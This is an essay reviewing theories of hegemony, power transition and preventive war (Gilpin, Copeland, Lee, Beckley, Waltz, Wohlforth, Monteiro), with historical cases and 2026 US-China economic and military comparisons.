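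At first the evidence seemed to favour Keohane. In the mid-1970s Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all warned that American decline would make the world economy less open and less stable. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, found that trade had continued to grow faster than output, but also that the decline had stopped. The United States produced 58% of the output of the OECD, a club of rich market economies, in 1953, 40% in 1970 and still 40% in 1986. The forecasters were wrong about American decline, so events in the 1980s could not show whether open trade would survive without a hegemon.

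Financial crises are a better test. In 2008 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, offered dollar loans to fourteen foreign central banks. Those that borrowed owed more than $500 billion at the peak. No international organisation could have supplied so much so quickly, which supports Kindleberger. The euro crisis is harder to interpret. In June 2012 Eichengreen and DeLong feared a repeat of 1931, because Germany was the obvious leader but did not want to lead, and the European Central Bank thought it lacked the authority. The next month the bank's president promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, and the panic subsided before the bank had bought any bonds under the programme that followed. An institution had done the leader's work, as Keohane would expect, although it would have struggled if the German government had opposed it.

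### Leadership and exploitation

Snidal distinguished a benevolent version of hegemonic stability theory, in which the hegemon pays for what others enjoy, from a coercive one, in which it makes them contribute. Krasner gives many examples of coercion. Britain intervened repeatedly in Latin America and forced India into the world economy, and the United States used its financial hold over Britain to end trade preferences among British territories. A hegemon can also profit from its position without threatening anyone. As Webb and Krasner noted, foreigners willingly hold dollars that the United States creates, so it can borrow heavily in its own currency.

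A defender of the theory can reply that coercion may leave everyone better off. Governments make citizens pay taxes because voluntary contributions would not pay for an army, and a hegemon that makes its allies share the cost of defence solves the same problem. This argument is reasonable as long as the hegemon spends the money on something the others want, but nothing in the theory implies that it will. In 1882 British officials abolished India's duties on imported cotton goods, partly to please manufacturers in Lancashire, and Indian mill owners had no vote on the matter. A hegemon that takes too much also creates the dissatisfaction that power transition theorists fear, though the states it exploits most are usually too weak to challenge it.

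### Gilpin's cycle

Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, starts from the argument that the most powerful states set up an international system to serve themselves, as powerful people do in any society. Ikenberry, in *Power, order, and change in world politics*, contrasts this with Waltz's version of realism, in which order is a by-product of states balancing against each other and nobody is in charge.

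The cycle begins in equilibrium, when many states may dislike the system but no powerful state expects to gain more from changing it than the attempt would cost. Growth and new technology then shift power unevenly, which lowers the cost of change for the states that gain power. A rising state expands its territory, political influence or trade until further expansion would cost at least as much as it brings in. For example, if successive provinces are worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 to a conqueror and cost 3, 5, 7 and 9 to take and hold, it stops after two.

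Gilpin thought that once a state becomes hegemon, the cost of maintaining its position tends to rise faster than the income that pays for it. Allies leave their defence to the hegemon, weapons become more expensive, its citizens consume more and invest less, and rivals copy the inventions that gave it its lead. If its income grows at 2% a year and the cost of its commitments at 4%, the share of its income spent on them doubles in about 36 years. Gilpin called this a tendency that other developments can offset. The theory needs that qualification, because the American share of rich countries' output held steady for at least sixteen years after 1970.

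A hegemon in this position can raise more revenue or cut its costs. To raise revenue, it can tax its own people more heavily, demand more from its dependants or become more productive. The last is the best solution, but it requires reforms that powerful groups at home often resist. To cut costs, it can attack the challenger while it still has the advantage, expand to a frontier that is easier to defend, or retrench by giving up commitments, sharing them with allies and making concessions. Britain retrenched after 1900 by accepting American predominance in the western hemisphere, allying with Japan in 1902 and settling its colonial quarrels with France in 1904. Retrenchment is risky because other states may take concessions as a sign of weakness and ask for more.

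### Prestige, and the lesson of Athens and Sparta

That drawback is serious in Gilpin's theory because a hegemon rules largely through prestige, meaning its reputation for power, especially military power. Prestige plays the role in international politics that authority plays within a country, so weaker states comply without the leader having to use force. The leader's right to rule rests on victory in the last great war, on the public goods it provides and on shared values or religion. Gilpin thought that public goods and shared values usually count for little. So although he accepted Kindleberger's point that leaders provide useful services, he did not expect gratitude for them to hold an order together.

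States win prestige mainly by winning wars, so prestige tends to reflect the distribution of power at the end of the last one. Forty years later, the rising state may demand more than its reputation seems to justify, while the old leader refuses demands it no longer has the strength to resist. The weaker side would give way if both could measure power exactly, but they cannot, because morale, leadership and luck all affect the outcome of a war. Gilpin took this argument from the economist Ralph Hawtrey, who thought that a country fights when it believes its diplomatic prestige falls short of its real strength.

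In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) took the idea that great wars follow a recurring course from Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the war between Athens and Sparta that began in 431 BC. Thucydides thought the real cause of that war was the growth of Athenian power and Sparta's alarm at it. Gilpin compared Thucydides' method to that of a Greek physician charting a disease from its first symptoms to recovery or death.

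Sparta had led Greece while power depended on farming and land armies. After the Persian wars, navies, trade and city walls mattered more, and Athens had the money and the commercial class to take advantage of them. Sparta could not make the same change, because its economy depended on forced labour and its rulers feared a revolt. Eventually the Spartans decided that their position would get worse the longer they waited, and they had only to choose when to fight.

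Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked when Sparta chose war. Gilpin replied that this hardly matters, since the Spartans believed Athens was still gaining power. His reply helps to explain Sparta's decision, but it fits poorly with a theory about real shifts in power. If a mistaken fear of decline is enough to start a hegemonic war, such a war could begin when no shift is under way, and a real shift that nobody notices might not lead to war.

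### Three modern hegemonic wars

Gilpin defined a hegemonic war as one that involves nearly every state in the system, decides which of them will lead, and is fought with few limits. He identified three in modern history: the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War. He treated the Second World War as a continuation of the First, because the Versailles settlement did not match the distribution of power.

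The two earlier wars fit the cycle less well than Gilpin suggested. In his own account, the Habsburgs were bidding for a European empire in the Thirty Years' War, and Britain and France had been competing for primacy for nearly a century before 1792. Neither war began with a rising state overtaking an established hegemon. A balance-of-power theorist could describe both as wars in which states combined to stop another state from becoming a hegemon. The Thirty Years' War also didn't produce a new hegemon. Gilpin conceded a great deal to balance-of-power theory when he wrote that for the next century and a half European states followed the principles of national interest and the balance of power, and that their wars tended to be limited as a result.

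Gilpin also acknowledged that the theory does not predict when a hegemonic war will come, who will start it or who will benefit. For example, Athens and Sparta exhausted each other, and Macedon later conquered Greece. He compared the theory to evolutionary biology, which he said explains the past without making testable predictions. The comparison is too generous to the theory, because biologists do make testable predictions, for instance about which fossils lie in which layers of rock.

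Gilpin did not think nuclear weapons had ended the cycle. He argued that statesmen seldom knowingly choose a hegemonic war and that a small war between nuclear powers could still grow beyond their control. Three years later the Soviet Union collapsed without a war. This counts only mildly against his theory, because he had always allowed for peaceful adjustment and the Soviet economy had never come close to overtaking the American one.

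### Where Gilpin and Organski part

Gilpin counted Organski's theory among the modern elaborations of Thucydides. Gilpin and Organski both thought that states live in a hierarchy, that those at the top shape the rules to suit themselves, and that uneven growth undermines the arrangement. They also thought a clear lead for the dominant state was safer than a narrow one.

Organski and Gilpin disagree about what drives shifts in power. Organski attributed them to the industrialisation of more populous countries. Gilpin included anything that makes changing the international system more worthwhile, so his account covers Athenian warships as well as German steelworks. Gilpin's hegemon can also exhaust itself, so it has more reason than Organski's dominant power to reconsider its spending and commitments.

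Organski and Gilpin also differ on whether a rising state can be satisfied with the existing order. In Organski's theory it can, and it may then overtake the leader peacefully. Gilpin expected a state's demands to grow with its power, because each gain makes the next change easier. A rising state that seems content may therefore not yet be strong enough to make change worthwhile. Organski's theory more easily explains why Britain and the United States did not fight when the United States overtook Britain. Gilpin's gives more reason to doubt a rising state's assurances.

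Organski held that the dissatisfied challenger starts the war. Gilpin said that his theory does not settle who starts it and that historians often cannot either. In his main example, the Peloponnesian War, the declining leader, Sparta, delivered the ultimatum because it feared a later war on worse terms.

Organski tied the danger of war to an observable event, the approach to parity, so researchers can compare the number of wars near an overtaking with the number at other times. Gilpin tied it to a mismatch between a state's power and its prestige, but he gave no figure for how large the mismatch must be before war becomes likely.

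## Preventive war by declining powers

Sparta chose war because it expected to be weaker later, and Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that great wars have generally started that way. He called his account dynamic differentials theory because it combines the gaps in power between states with whether leaders expect those gaps to grow or shrink.

Copeland's main objection to Organski and Gilpin is that a rising state gains by waiting. Suppose it values the prize of a war at 100, would lose 30 in the fighting, and has a 40% chance of winning today but a 60% chance in ten years. A war now is worth 10 to it, and a war later is worth 30. Copeland thought this held even for a state that wants status, since a quick victory brings more status than a narrow one. The declining state's chance of winning falls from 60% to 40% over the same period, so if it expects to fight at all, it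 should fight soon.

Copeland criticized balance-of-power theory almost as harshly. Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs all went to war when the two sides were roughly equal, and the balanced alliances of 1914 did not keep the peace. He objected that the theory considers only the distribution of power at a given moment. Two governments with the same lead today may make opposite decisions if one expects to keep it and the other expects to lose it.

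### Strong now, weak later

Copeland distinguishes military, economic and potential power. Military power is the force a state can use now, economic power is its total output, and potential power is whatever could eventually become output, such as population, raw materials, education and undeveloped land. A state can lead in one and trail badly in another. In the late 1930s Germany had the most formidable army in Europe, but the Soviet Union had about twice as many people and far more land and raw materials.

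Wei Zongyou (2002), in *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读* ("Another realist interpretation of the origins of major war"), describes how Copeland classified decline. A state may stagnate because its economy, technology and social base are falling behind those of other states. Or it may be strong militarily but inferior in economic and potential power, so that its rivals can overtake it in time. Copeland regarded both conditions as deep and nearly impossible to reverse, and expected them to lead to preventive war. He distinguished them from a "power oscillation", a setback caused by a rival's short-term success in an arms race or in winning allies. A government can often reverse such a setback by taking a harder line, without deliberately going to war.

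A hard line may provoke a war nobody intended, so leaders have to weigh the risk of decline against the risk of a spiral into war. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of remaining secure if it starts a war now. A hard line carries a 15% chance of an unintended war, in which the state's chance of remaining secure is also 60%. If the hard line doesn't lead to war, the state has a 92% chance of remaining secure when its decline is reversible, but only 55% when it isn't. The table shows the overall chance of remaining secure under each policy.

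| Expected decline | Accommodate | Hard line | War now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 90% | 87% | 60% |
| Serious but reversible | 70% | 87% | 60% |
| Deep and irreversible | 50% | 56% | 60% |

War is equally risky in every row. It becomes the best choice in the last row only because the alternatives have become worse. Copeland can therefore describe a very dangerous decision as rational, and he thinks the theory can explain it without greed or "dissatisfaction with the status quo".

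### Why the number of great powers matters

In a multipolar system, a state that fights one rival has to worry about the others. Suppose four great powers have 100 units of military strength each. If A fights B and both lose half their strength, A is left with 50 units against two bystanders with 100 each. Copeland therefore expected a declining state in a multipolar system to attack only if it was clearly stronger than each of its rivals and had some hope of beating them all together.

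In a bipolar system, no third state is strong enough to exploit an exhausted winner. A declining great power could lose half its army and still be much stronger than the third-strongest state, so it may attack when it is only equal to its rival, or even somewhat weaker. This is the opposite of Waltz's view that two great powers are safer than several. Copeland agreed with older realists that alliances give a threatened state in a multipolar system another way to protect itself.

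### Germany in 1939

Copeland tested the theory on thirteen cases in ten periods, from ancient Greece to the 1960s. He concluded that declining powers brought on all seven major wars before 1900, including the Thirty Years' War, the Seven Years' War and the wars of Louis XIV and Napoleon. Most of the book deals with the twentieth century. Copeland attributes the First World War to Germany's fear of a rising Russia and explains the Second in much the same way.

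On this account, Hitler and his generals saw the Soviet Union as Germany's main long-term threat, and rapid Soviet industrialisation in the 1920s and 1930s made them more aware of how far Germany lagged in potential power. Rearmament had given Germany a military lead that could not last. Copeland cites estimates by Jacek Kugler and William Domke that Germany's mobilised military power in 1939–40 was almost twice that of Britain and France combined. If so, Germany was well past parity with Britain and had the marked superiority that Copeland's theory requires in a multipolar system.

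Germany signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in August 1939 and then fought Poland, Britain and France, which is an obvious difficulty for Copeland's argument. Copeland can answer that Germany had to secure its western flank before it attacked the Soviet Union, as it did in June 1941. But Hitler had already called for the conquest of Russian land in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, when he thought the Soviet state was close to collapse and so had no reason to fear its growth.

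Many historians treat Hitler's ambition as central to explaining the war. The New York Review of Books describes Gerhard Weinberg's Hitler as obsessed with race and bent on war for its own sake, a man who would have liked to fight in September 1938 and resented the compromise the British forced on him. A reviewer in a roundtable at ISSF, a forum on security studies, doubted that Hitler went to war in 1939 because his lead in armaments was already shrinking. The reviewer thought Hitler's confrontation with the western powers had gone too far for him to pull back easily, but that the shifting balance mattered a great deal between September 1939 and December 1941. Copeland's explanation therefore seems more convincing for the invasion of the Soviet Union than for the invasion of Poland.

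Wei admired the book's logic and use of archives but warned that readers might not accept its account of the two world wars. Reed (2001) was more favourable in the *American Political Science Review*, calling Copeland's diagnosis and prescription "substantially correct".

### The Cuban missile crisis

Copeland also wanted to explain crises that stopped short of war. He argued that in the main crises of the early Cold War, the state that foresaw its own decline brought on the dangerous phase. In October 1962, that state was the United States. It had many times more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union, but the missiles going into Cuba would have roughly doubled the number of land-based Soviet missiles able to reach American cities.

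This was a power oscillation, since removing the missiles would restore the previous balance. As the theory predicts, President Kennedy rejected both an immediate air strike and letting the missiles stay, announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and accepted some risk that a clash at sea would escalate. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

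It is less clear that Kennedy's advisers were worried about the military balance. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told them on the first day that the missiles did not change it, although the military chiefs disagreed. Kennedy had also publicly warned the Soviet Union against such a deployment, and he feared looking weak if he did nothing. The case is also a weak test of Copeland's theory because it would count in his favour whether the crisis began with the American blockade, imposed out of fear of decline, or with the Soviet shipment, which Khrushchev sent partly because the United States was pulling far ahead in long-range weapons.

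Historians also disagree about how close the Cold War came to a deliberate preventive attack. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, Marc Trachtenberg thinks the impulse was much stronger than many scholars realised, but two of the three reviewers of his work found him a little too enthusiastic about the idea.

### Levy on the preventive motive

The political scientist Jack Levy studied the same problem before Copeland and was more cautious about what it could explain. His *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) treated the preventive motive as a link between a shift in power and a decision for war, and as one cause among several. The strength of this motive depends on how fast leaders expect their military position to decline, how far behind they expect to end up, how likely they think a later war is, and whether they can win now with acceptable losses.

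Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 shows how these expectations can combine. In 1955 Egypt arranged to buy many Czech weapons, which threatened to overturn the local balance quickly. Israeli leaders believed that a "second round" of war was coming anyway, and at first they could not get comparable weapons from France or the United States. By the following autumn they had British and French support for an attack and a good chance of winning. Levy's later article *Preventive War* used the case to warn against labelling whole wars as preventive. Fear of decline may have been necessary for this war, but other conditions were necessary too, and Levy knew of no war in which that fear was sufficient.

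Weak states rarely start preventive wars, however frightening their future looks, because a state must be able to win now. A state with an enormous lead over a growing rival has little to fear yet. The motive should therefore be strongest in between, when a state is still ahead but can see that its lead will disappear. Levy also thought a permanent shift in power was more dangerous than a temporary one. In the mid-1930s the British government expected Germany's advantage to pass once Britain had rearmed, so it preferred to gain time by making concessions.

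Levy drew on experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people tended to gamble to avoid a certain loss but to accept a certain gain. If governments behave the same way, a declining state will take risks that a rising one avoids. This supports Copeland, who expected the declining state to attack, over Organski, who expected the rising one to, but it is hard to reconcile with Copeland's assumption that leaders are rational. Domestic politics also matters. Bismarck repeatedly blocked his generals' demands for preventive war, which he compared to suicide for fear of death, and German generals gained more influence after he left office in 1890. Levy thought democracies were probably more reluctant to fight preventive wars, but that Schweller went too far in claiming they never do.

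Some of the most alarming shifts in power are sudden. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian railway would soon let Russia move far more troops to East Asia. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from crossing the nuclear threshold, and some strategists worry that a breakthrough in AI could provoke a similar attack. Standard power indices such as CINC would hardly register a railway or a reactor, which may be one reason Lemke found no consistent effect of the preventive motive in his statistical study. But a historian who looks for a frightening shift only after a war has broken out will nearly always find one.

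### Whether the decliner has a quick way to win

Many declining states have feared the future without attacking. Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, argued that whether they attack depends on their military plans. An attrition strategy wears down the enemy's main force in a series of frontal battles. A manoeuvre strategy goes around that force or through a weak point to paralyse the enemy from behind, as Germany did to France in May 1940.

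A declining state with a manoeuvre plan expects to win quickly with few losses, but it also expects to lose that chance once its growing rival eventually has enough troops to cover its own weak points. The plan also makes bargaining harder because it only works if it stays secret, so the rising state underestimates the danger and offers too little to prevent war. With an attrition plan, both sides can judge the likely result by counting men and guns, and the declining state loses less by waiting.

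Lee used the bargaining argument against Copeland. If a declining state is obviously superior, its rival should be frightened into making large concessions, so Copeland needs to explain why diplomacy fails in that case. Lee also denied that a war between equals must be long, since a clever plan can defeat an equal or even a stronger army.

Lee tested the theories on twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 in which the weaker state's GDP had changed by at least 20% relative to the stronger's over roughly a decade. A theory had to predict both whether war broke out and who started it.

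| Theory | Pairs correctly predicted, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Lee's strategic theory | 7 |
| Copeland's dynamic differentials theory | 4 |
| Offence-defence theory (war is likelier when attacking is easier than defending) | 3 |
| Power transition theory | 2 |

Lee estimates that coin tosses would have given about three correct answers. All five declining states with manoeuvre plans attacked, but the shift passed peacefully for only two of the seven with attrition plans. Lee's theory is therefore much better at identifying dangerous cases than safe ones.

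Copeland mostly chose wars and crises as cases, which makes it hard to see how often states decline without either. Lee's test is fairer in that respect because Lee chose cases by the size of the power shift. But the ten pairs that fought come from only five wars. In four of the pairs, Lee counts Germany as the rising attacker, against France and Britain in both world wars. Copeland would say that Germany fought those countries because it was declining relative to Russia. Much of the disagreement about the theories' records therefore depends on which of Germany's rivals mattered most to its leaders. Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941 are more damaging to Copeland's theory, because in both cases Japan lacked the marked superiority that the theory requires in a multipolar system.

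Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a government that has already decided on war will tell its generals to find a way to win it quickly. Lee replied that if governments could have a plan for quick victory whenever they wanted one, none would ever choose attrition. That is a fair answer, but it only shows that wanting a plan is not enough to get one. Governments that want war may still search harder for such a plan.

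### States whose own rise is stalling

Michael Beckley offers a different answer to Copeland's question of why a rising state would ever attack: a state that thinks its rise is about to end no longer gains by waiting. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he argues that the most dangerous countries of the past 150 years have been peaking powers, which he defines as rising powers whose economic booms have slowed but not yet stopped. The boom has given them the means to expand, and the slowdown gives them a reason to do it quickly.

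In an earlier paper, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley looked for great powers that had grown by at least 3.5% a year for a decade before their average growth fell by at least half over the next decade. He found nearly a dozen and reported that none quietly accepted slower growth. The United States built a large navy and fought Spain after its growth slowed in the late nineteenth century. Russia occupied Manchuria, and Japan and Germany went to war for resources in the 1930s and 1940s.

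Beckley argues that how violently a state expands depends on whether foreign markets are open and how much of the economy the government controls. A government tied to its big companies finds it hard to let them fail, so it tries to secure markets and raw materials for them abroad. All the state-dominated economies that faced closing markets, including imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, turned to military coercion or conquest.

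The broader claim depends on a loose definition of expansion. When Japan's growth slowed in the 1970s, it bought foreign companies and property, lent money to its exporters and began patrolling sea lanes up to 1,000 miles from its coast. Beckley counts this as expansion, but it was not the start of a hegemonic war. Fast-growing powers also build navies and invest abroad, so a proper test would compare peaking powers with powers whose booms continued. The narrower finding about state-run economies and closed markets is more interesting, though it rests on only five states.

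### Different declines, different dangers

Copeland, Lee and Beckley all think leaders start wars because they expect the future to be worse. The three scholars mean different things by a worse future and would look for different warning signs.

| Author | What the aggressor fears | What makes an attack likely |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A deep, lasting decline relative to a rival | Military superiority, or near-equality in a bipolar system |
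| Lee | Losing a plan that promises quick victory | A manoeuvre strategy that the rival has underestimated |
| Beckley | The end of its own rise | A sharp slowdown, especially with closing markets and a state-run economy |

A peaking power in Beckley's sense is not necessarily declining relative to its rivals. In a passage reproduced by Tufts University, he notes that an economic slump may not immediately alter the balance of power. A state whose growth falls from 10% to 5% is still catching up with a rival that grows at 2%. Copeland would call that state a rising power with good reason to wait, while Beckley would expect it to act aggressively.

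Copeland's later work narrows the gap between them. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, his *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. A state that depends on foreign oil or markets and expects to lose them can foresee its own decline even while its army is strong. Copeland judged that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong part in thirty of forty periods he studied. Japan is the clearest example, because the American embargo of 1941 left it running out of oil and convinced its leaders that they had to fight soon. The theory also helps explain why the Soviet Union did not attack in the 1980s, even though its decline was deep and took place in a bipolar system. Copeland partly credits the lifting of American trade sanctions, but nuclear weapons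 had also made a preventive war close to suicidal.

The authors' differences matter most for relations between the United States and China. According to Wei, Copeland expected in 2000 that a rising China would remain peaceful, and thought the danger would come later, from an American government that saw its own decline as deep and irreversible. Beckley sees the more urgent danger in a slowing China that may try to seize Taiwan while it still can. He told Tufts Now (2026) that the world's great powers were stagnating, which would make it rarer for one state to overtake another but leave more states with disappointed ambitions.

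Beckley and Copeland agree more in their advice than in their diagnoses. Beckley wants the United States to weaken selected Chinese capabilities quickly, but advises against a full technological embargo because it could provoke a violent response. Copeland recommends keeping trade open as long as China avoids aggression, backed by enough American military strength in East Asia to deter an attack. He thinks all-out economic containment could push China into war over Taiwan or the South China Sea.

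## The balance-of-power reply

Copeland and Beckley both advise the United States on managing its lead over China. Waltz thought other countries had good reason to want that lead to end, however the United States used it. The years since 1991 are the best modern test of his view, because the Soviet collapse left the United States without a comparably strong rival.

### Why a preponderant power alarms others

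Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, called unipolarity the least durable distribution of power. A state without a rival takes on too many tasks abroad and weakens itself. Even if it shows restraint, weaker states cannot be sure that this will last, so they balance against it. Waltz pointed to the coalitions that formed against Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler.

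Waltz also thought that a lone great power would behave erratically. During the Cold War, fear of the Soviet Union kept American policy fairly steady, and allies could plan around it. Without a serious threat, policy depends more on domestic politics. By his account, the United States did little about the war in Bosnia until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in a presidential election.

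A very strong state can also get its way without a war. The United States landed 23,000 troops in the Dominican Republic in 1965, and in the early 1970s it undermined the elected government of Chile without openly using force. Neither episode appears in the standard list of interstate wars, so a researcher who counts only wars will miss some of what weaker states fear.

Liberal and republican thinkers reach a similar conclusion from domestic politics. James Madison argued in 1788 that a constitution must set one part of government against another, because rulers are not angels. Waltz asked why unbalanced power should be any safer between countries than within one. He also quoted Immanuel Kant's view that a stronger neighbour can injure a weaker country by its mere existence, "prior to any action at all". The philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave with a kind master is still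 unfree, because the master may stop being kind. If that is right, a preponderant power's good intentions cannot answer the objection.

The domestic comparison is imperfect, though, because a court can check a president without a battle, while states check each other by threatening to fight. A republican could therefore distrust preponderance without welcoming a balance of power. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that republican thinkers feared anarchy as well as domination and looked for institutions that would limit both.

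### A lead too large to balance

Many scholars in the 1990s expected other powers to balance against the United States fairly soon. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that they would not, because the American lead was too large for balancing to make sense. If the leader has 100 units of power and the next four states have 25, 20, 15 and 10, all four together have only 70. A state that joins their coalition earns the leader's hostility and is still not safe, so it does better to stay on good terms with the leader.

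Geography strengthens the argument. The United States is an ocean away from every other major power, so if Japan doubled its forces to gain independence from Washington, China and South Korea would feel threatened long before the United States did and would probably respond. The American military lead was also enormous. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, expected the United States to spend more on its military in 2003 than the next 15 to 20 countries combined.

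Wohlforth thought this lead would last and would keep the peace. He argued that rivalry over leadership of the system had caused many of the worst wars, and that no state could hope to win such a contest against an opponent so far ahead. The leader also had the means and the motive to calm quarrels among the other major powers before they started arms races. He worried most that the United States would lose interest and withdraw. Organski would have agreed with most of this as long as the gap stayed wide.

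Great powers have not fought each other since 1991, as Wohlforth expected given the United States' large lead in power. But the United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other during the Cold War either, when neither had such a lead. Nuclear weapons could explain the absence of war in both periods, and the record since 1991 can't separate their effect from that of the American lead.

### The wars of a lone great power

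Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, accepted that a world with one great power cannot, by definition, have a war between great powers, and asked what happens to the other states. In a world with two or more great powers, a small state threatened by one can look for protection from another. In a unipolar world it has no other great power to turn to. Most small states therefore accommodate the leader. A few, which Monteiro calls recalcitrant minor powers, dislike the existing arrangements too much to do so, often because the leader is allied with a neighbour they have fought.

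Such a state can make itself safe only by building up its own strength, and nuclear weapons are the surest way. The leader wants to prevent this because a nuclear-armed opponent is almost impossible to coerce. If the small state refuses to give up its programme, the leader has a reason to attack before the weapons are ready. This is preventive war by a state that is about to lose its ability to coerce one opponent, even though it is not declining overall.

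War can also begin when a small state misjudges what the leader will tolerate. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 believing that the United States would let it, and an American-led coalition drove it out. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said afterwards, "We don't have a patron anymore". Serbia made a similar mistake over Kosovo in 1999. It hoped that Russia would protect it, but Russia eventually pressed it to accept NATO's terms.

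Monteiro argues that withdrawal would not solve the problem, because if the leader stops policing the world, the other major powers have to look after themselves and may fight each other. So the leader can choose between policies that involve it in wars with small states and a policy that risks larger wars among the other major powers.

Monteiro supported the argument by counting the great-power years spent in interstate wars, where a great-power year is one great power in one year.

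| Period | Great powers | Great-power years at war | Share at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Eight, not all at once | 143 of 791 | 18% |
| 1946–1989 | The United States and the Soviet Union | 14 of 88 | 16% |
| 1990–2011 | The United States | 13 of 22 | 59% |

The contrast between the last two rows is partly an effect of averaging. Korea and Vietnam, where the great power at war was the United States, appear to account for 13 of the 14 war years between 1946 and 1989. If so, the United States was at war in about 30% of those years, and the Soviet Union's years of peace lowered the average. The American share would have doubled after 1989, a large increase but much smaller than the one the table shows.

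Years at war are also a poor measure of how bad the wars were. About 7,000 American troops died in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with more than 90,000 in Korea and Vietnam. Replying to Monteiro in *Article Review 17*, Wohlforth (2012) called the count of war years a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". He thought the period after 1990 was the most peaceful on record by nearly every other measure, including the number of wars and deaths and the chance that a given state was at war. He added that most of the cost of those two wars came from fighting insurgents after the enemy government had fallen, which a theory about relations between states does not explain.

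But Wohlforth also conceded that American preponderance alone does not explain the low level of conflict among the other major powers, and that the explanation must include the American decision to provide security in the main regions. The peace he described therefore depends on the leader's policy, which Waltz thought nobody could rely on.

Later events support Monteiro's argument about small states better than they support his statistics. He named Iran and North Korea as the leading recalcitrant states with nuclear programmes. The United States has not attacked North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, but it has attacked Iran, which did not build one. Wohlforth's description of the period looks less secure since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and began the largest war in Europe since 1945, although no two great powers have fought each other directly there.

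### Was balancing only delayed?

Waltz did not think the missing coalition refuted his theory. Earlier great wars had left several strong states standing, so a new balance formed quickly, whereas after 1991 no state was ready to take the Soviet Union's place. His theory could predict that a balance would return but not when. That limit is a fair description of social science in general, but it makes his prediction very hard to disprove.

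Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, was more willing to admit a mistake. He wrote that he and Waltz had been wrong to predict in the early 1990s that new great powers would soon emerge. They had underestimated how strongly other major powers would want to align with the United States despite resenting its strength, and had overlooked domestic problems in Russia, China, Germany and Japan. They had also failed to see that it is easier to stop a state from becoming a hegemon than to balance against one that already is.

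Layne nevertheless thought that states were resisting American power in less obvious ways. In "soft balancing", governments use diplomacy, international law and institutions to obstruct the leader, as France and Germany did at the United Nations before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In "economic prebalancing", a state closes the economic and technological gap with the leader before building up its arms, as Layne believed China was doing. In "leash-slipping", allies arm themselves to gain an independent foreign policy, not because they fear the leader will attack them.

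Much of the behaviour in these categories would occur even if states were not balancing against the United States. China had good reason to want to be rich in 2006, whether or not it resented the United States, and allies disagreed with Washington throughout the Cold War. Economic prebalancing is a convincing explanation only if the state later turns its wealth into military power. China has since done so on a large scale, which makes Layne's reading of it seem more plausible now than it did then.

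### Older systems of states

Waltz's historical examples all come from Europe since about 1500. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined eight cases covering more than 2,000 years, mainly from other places and earlier times. They found no general tendency towards balance. In most of the systems, one state eventually dominated the rest. Assyria did so in the ancient Near East, Rome in the Mediterranean, and Qin in China, where it conquered the last of its six rivals in 221 BC. Some Greek cities resisted Persia and defeated it in 480–479 BC, but many others stayed neutral or took the Persian side.

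Threatened states often failed to combine because each hoped others would stop the conqueror. They also struggled to copy the reforms that had made the conqueror strong, because those reforms usually threatened powerful people at home. Where no state achieved domination, it was often because the would-be conqueror could not govern what it had taken, or because new states had entered the system from outside. Wohlforth and his co-authors concluded that the history contradicts any theory that expects systems to move towards balance.

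This is strong evidence against Waltz's claim that balances return. It does not test the separate claim that a balance prevents great wars. It also does not show that preponderance is a safe goal, since Assyria, Rome and Qin all reached it by conquest. A defender of Waltz can argue, too, that conquest has become much harder. Qin's rivals did not have nuclear weapons, and a state that has them can survive without allies.

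Other scholars came to similar conclusions at about the same time. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), Daniel Nexon summarised his review of four books on the subject and judged that their evidence made the stronger versions of the theory untenable. He thought a weaker version was defensible, in which states try to balance but do not necessarily produce a balance.

### The United States and China in 2026

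The argument that a balance of power is returning now depends on China. Economists compare economies either at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries.

| Measure | United States | China | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at market prices, 2026 | $32.64 trillion | $21.55 trillion | 66% |
| Output at purchasing-power parity, 2026 | $31.82 trillion | $43.49 trillion | 137% |
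| Military spending, 2024 | $997 billion | about $314 billion | 31% |

The market figures are International Monetary Fund forecasts from October, reported in Visual Capitalist's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). They give the United States about 25% of world output and China about 17%. The purchasing-power figures come from Brand Spur's *China Leads Global Economy Rankings As Nigeria Emerges Africa’s Biggest Economy* (2026) and correspond to roughly 15% for the United States and 20% for China. The totals for American output differ only because the forecasts have different dates.

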